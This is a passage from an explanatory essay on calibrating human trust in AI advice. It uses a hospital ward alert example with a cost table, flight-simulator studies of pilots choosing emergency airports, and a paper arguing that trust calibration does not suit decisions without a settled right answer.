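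Those measures also count every error equally. Ziyang Guo and colleagues (2024) compare people with an ideal user who has the same information, interprets it correctly and knows the cost of each kind of error. A simplified version for the ward uses the 135 alerts from the silent trial. If a miss is twice as bad as a needless action, the threshold is 33.3%, and the ideal user acts on the 60 alerts with a score of 50% or 90%. The table counts a needless action as 1 and a miss as 2, and covers only patients with an alert:

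| | Alerts acted on | Needless actions | Missed patients | Cost | Loss against ideal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal user | 60 | 29 | 9 | 47 | 0 |
| Nurse who acts only on scores of 90% | 20 | 5 | 25 | 55 | 8 |
| Nurse who acts on 60 poorly chosen alerts | 60 | 36 | 16 | 68 | 21 |
| Nurse who acts on every alert | 135 | 95 | 0 | 95 | 48 |

Guo and colleagues distinguish between two losses, one caused by following a tool too often or too seldom and the other by failing to tell good advice from bad. The nurse who acts on only 20 alerts chooses them well but acts too seldom, so a clearer ward rule might be enough. The nurse who acts on 60 poorly chosen alerts acts on the right number, but she needs better information about each case or help using it.

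Even the ideal user has a cost of 47, because she cannot tell from the scores which of the 60 alerts are false. Henrique and Santos use a stricter measure, the reward people lose compared with always making the best choice. By that measure, the ideal user would appear to have poorly calibrated trust, even though nobody could do better with the same information.

### Support before the decision

Some operators doubt that judging a tool's recommendations should be part of their job. For *Resilience Through Appropriation*, Zhang, Storath and colleagues interviewed eight pilots about tools for choosing an airport in an emergency. Seven said they would have to be able to rely on such a tool and did not want to wonder whether it was right while making the decision. One asked whether judging the recommendations would be necessary "every single time". Some of the remarks also appear in the 2022 paper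 by Storath, Zhang and colleagues, so the eight pilots probably include that study's three.

The same pilots did not want to trust the tool blindly. Six said they would double-check it, and five said they would first reach their own decision. Zhang, Storath and colleagues suggest that a tool could also help before anything goes wrong, by supporting pilots as they follow the weather and keep a second airport in mind, which they already do during a normal flight.

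In *Beyond Recommendations*, Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024) compared four kinds of support in a flight simulator, using 32 pilots in groups of eight. The first group had a table of nearby airports that used no AI and could be opened in an emergency. The second received recommendations when an emergency occurred. The third had continuous support, in which the table was available throughout the flight and highlighted possible problems but recommended nothing. The fourth had continuous support followed by recommendations.

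In one scenario, Hamburg airport closed about an hour before landing. The AI recommended Hanover without accounting for the many other flights that would divert there. One pilot without AI chose Hanover without considering the traffic, as did six with recommendations, four with continuous support and three with both. Only the increase with recommendations was statistically significant, and the groups were too small to establish that continuous support is safer. The highlights also misled some pilots. The display marked slightly wet runways at Berlin and some other airports in red, and many pilots found the colour hard to ignore even though they considered the runways safe.

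Earlier support may save time. After an engine failure, pilots with both kinds of support decided about two minutes faster than pilots without AI. In a medical emergency, they decided 82 seconds faster than pilots with recommendations alone, although the evidence for this difference was weaker (p = 0.07). Many had already picked Casablanca for an urgent landing, so they could use the recommendation to confirm their plan.

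A ward could offer similar support by showing trends in each patient's readings throughout the shift. The nurse would then already have an opinion about the patient's condition when an alert appeared. But if the display highlighted certain readings, that would also be a kind of advice, and she would still need to know how often a highlighted reading signals a real problem.

The pilots objected mainly to assessing the tool in the middle of an emergency. A hospital can do most of that assessment in advance, which is why the example display includes a ward rule for each score. One pilot also wanted to see whether the data were new or half a day old, which the display shows. Zhang, Storath and colleagues write that trust calibration remains important.

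In the Hanover study, the researchers had told every pilot that the AI considered only what the table showed, yet six of the eight pilots with recommendations overlooked the traffic. Nurses may likewise overlook the display's list of things the tool does not consider, so a test should include patients who are clearly confused but have normal readings.

### Decisions without a settled right answer

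*Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* argues that research on AI advice has applied trust calibration to problems it does not suit. In its main example, a hiker reaches a fork in heavy fog, with a storm approaching. An AI correctly recommends the left path as the shorter one, but length is not the only thing that matters. The hiker takes that path, finds no trees for shelter, slips on the wet ground and suffers a head injury.

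The paper uses decision theory's distinction between small-world and large-world problems. In a small-world problem, people know the possible states and consequences, and they know the probabilities or could in principle learn them. In a large-world problem, some options and consequences are unknown, and people may not have settled what they want. Calibrating trust requires a fixed right answer to judge the advice against. A large-world problem may have no such answer, and the AI may itself change the person's goals.

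The paper also distinguishes three levels of decision: choosing an option, choosing how to decide, and working out the goals and options. Following an AI is one way to decide, and others include applying a rule or moving in small steps. A hiker who thinks only about whether to trust the AI may never consider waiting for the fog to clear.

Much of this objection does not apply to the ward alert. The hospital has defined deterioration and set a time limit, and it can count the outcomes. The paper accepts that trust calibration is useful for well-defined problems like this. The objection does apply to what the nurse does next. A patient near the end of life may have refused intensive care, and it would then be wrong to move him there even if the alert is right about his condition. The display can help the nurse judge whether he will deteriorate, but to learn what he wants she has to ask him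 or his family, or check his records.

The paper criticises Guo and colleagues' framework for assuming that people already know how bad each kind of error is and have settled what the problem is. The first assumption matters even on the ward. The nurse who acts on every alert has a loss of 48 if a miss is twice as bad as a needless action, but a loss of zero if it is nine times as bad, because the ideal user would then act on every alert too. If staff disagree about how much worse a miss is, the hospital should report the loss at several thresholds.

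The paper suggests instead judging the process by whether the person took account of their goals and chose a suitable way to decide. It offers no tested measure of this, and concedes that most people would find it absurd to call the hiker's choice a success after the injury.

For some decisions, such as whether a family needs help, people may never agree on the right answer, so no tool can show a meaningful hit rate for the decision itself. A tool can still show how often it correctly predicts a narrower event, such as a child's removal from home within two years, as long as the display names that event beside the figure.
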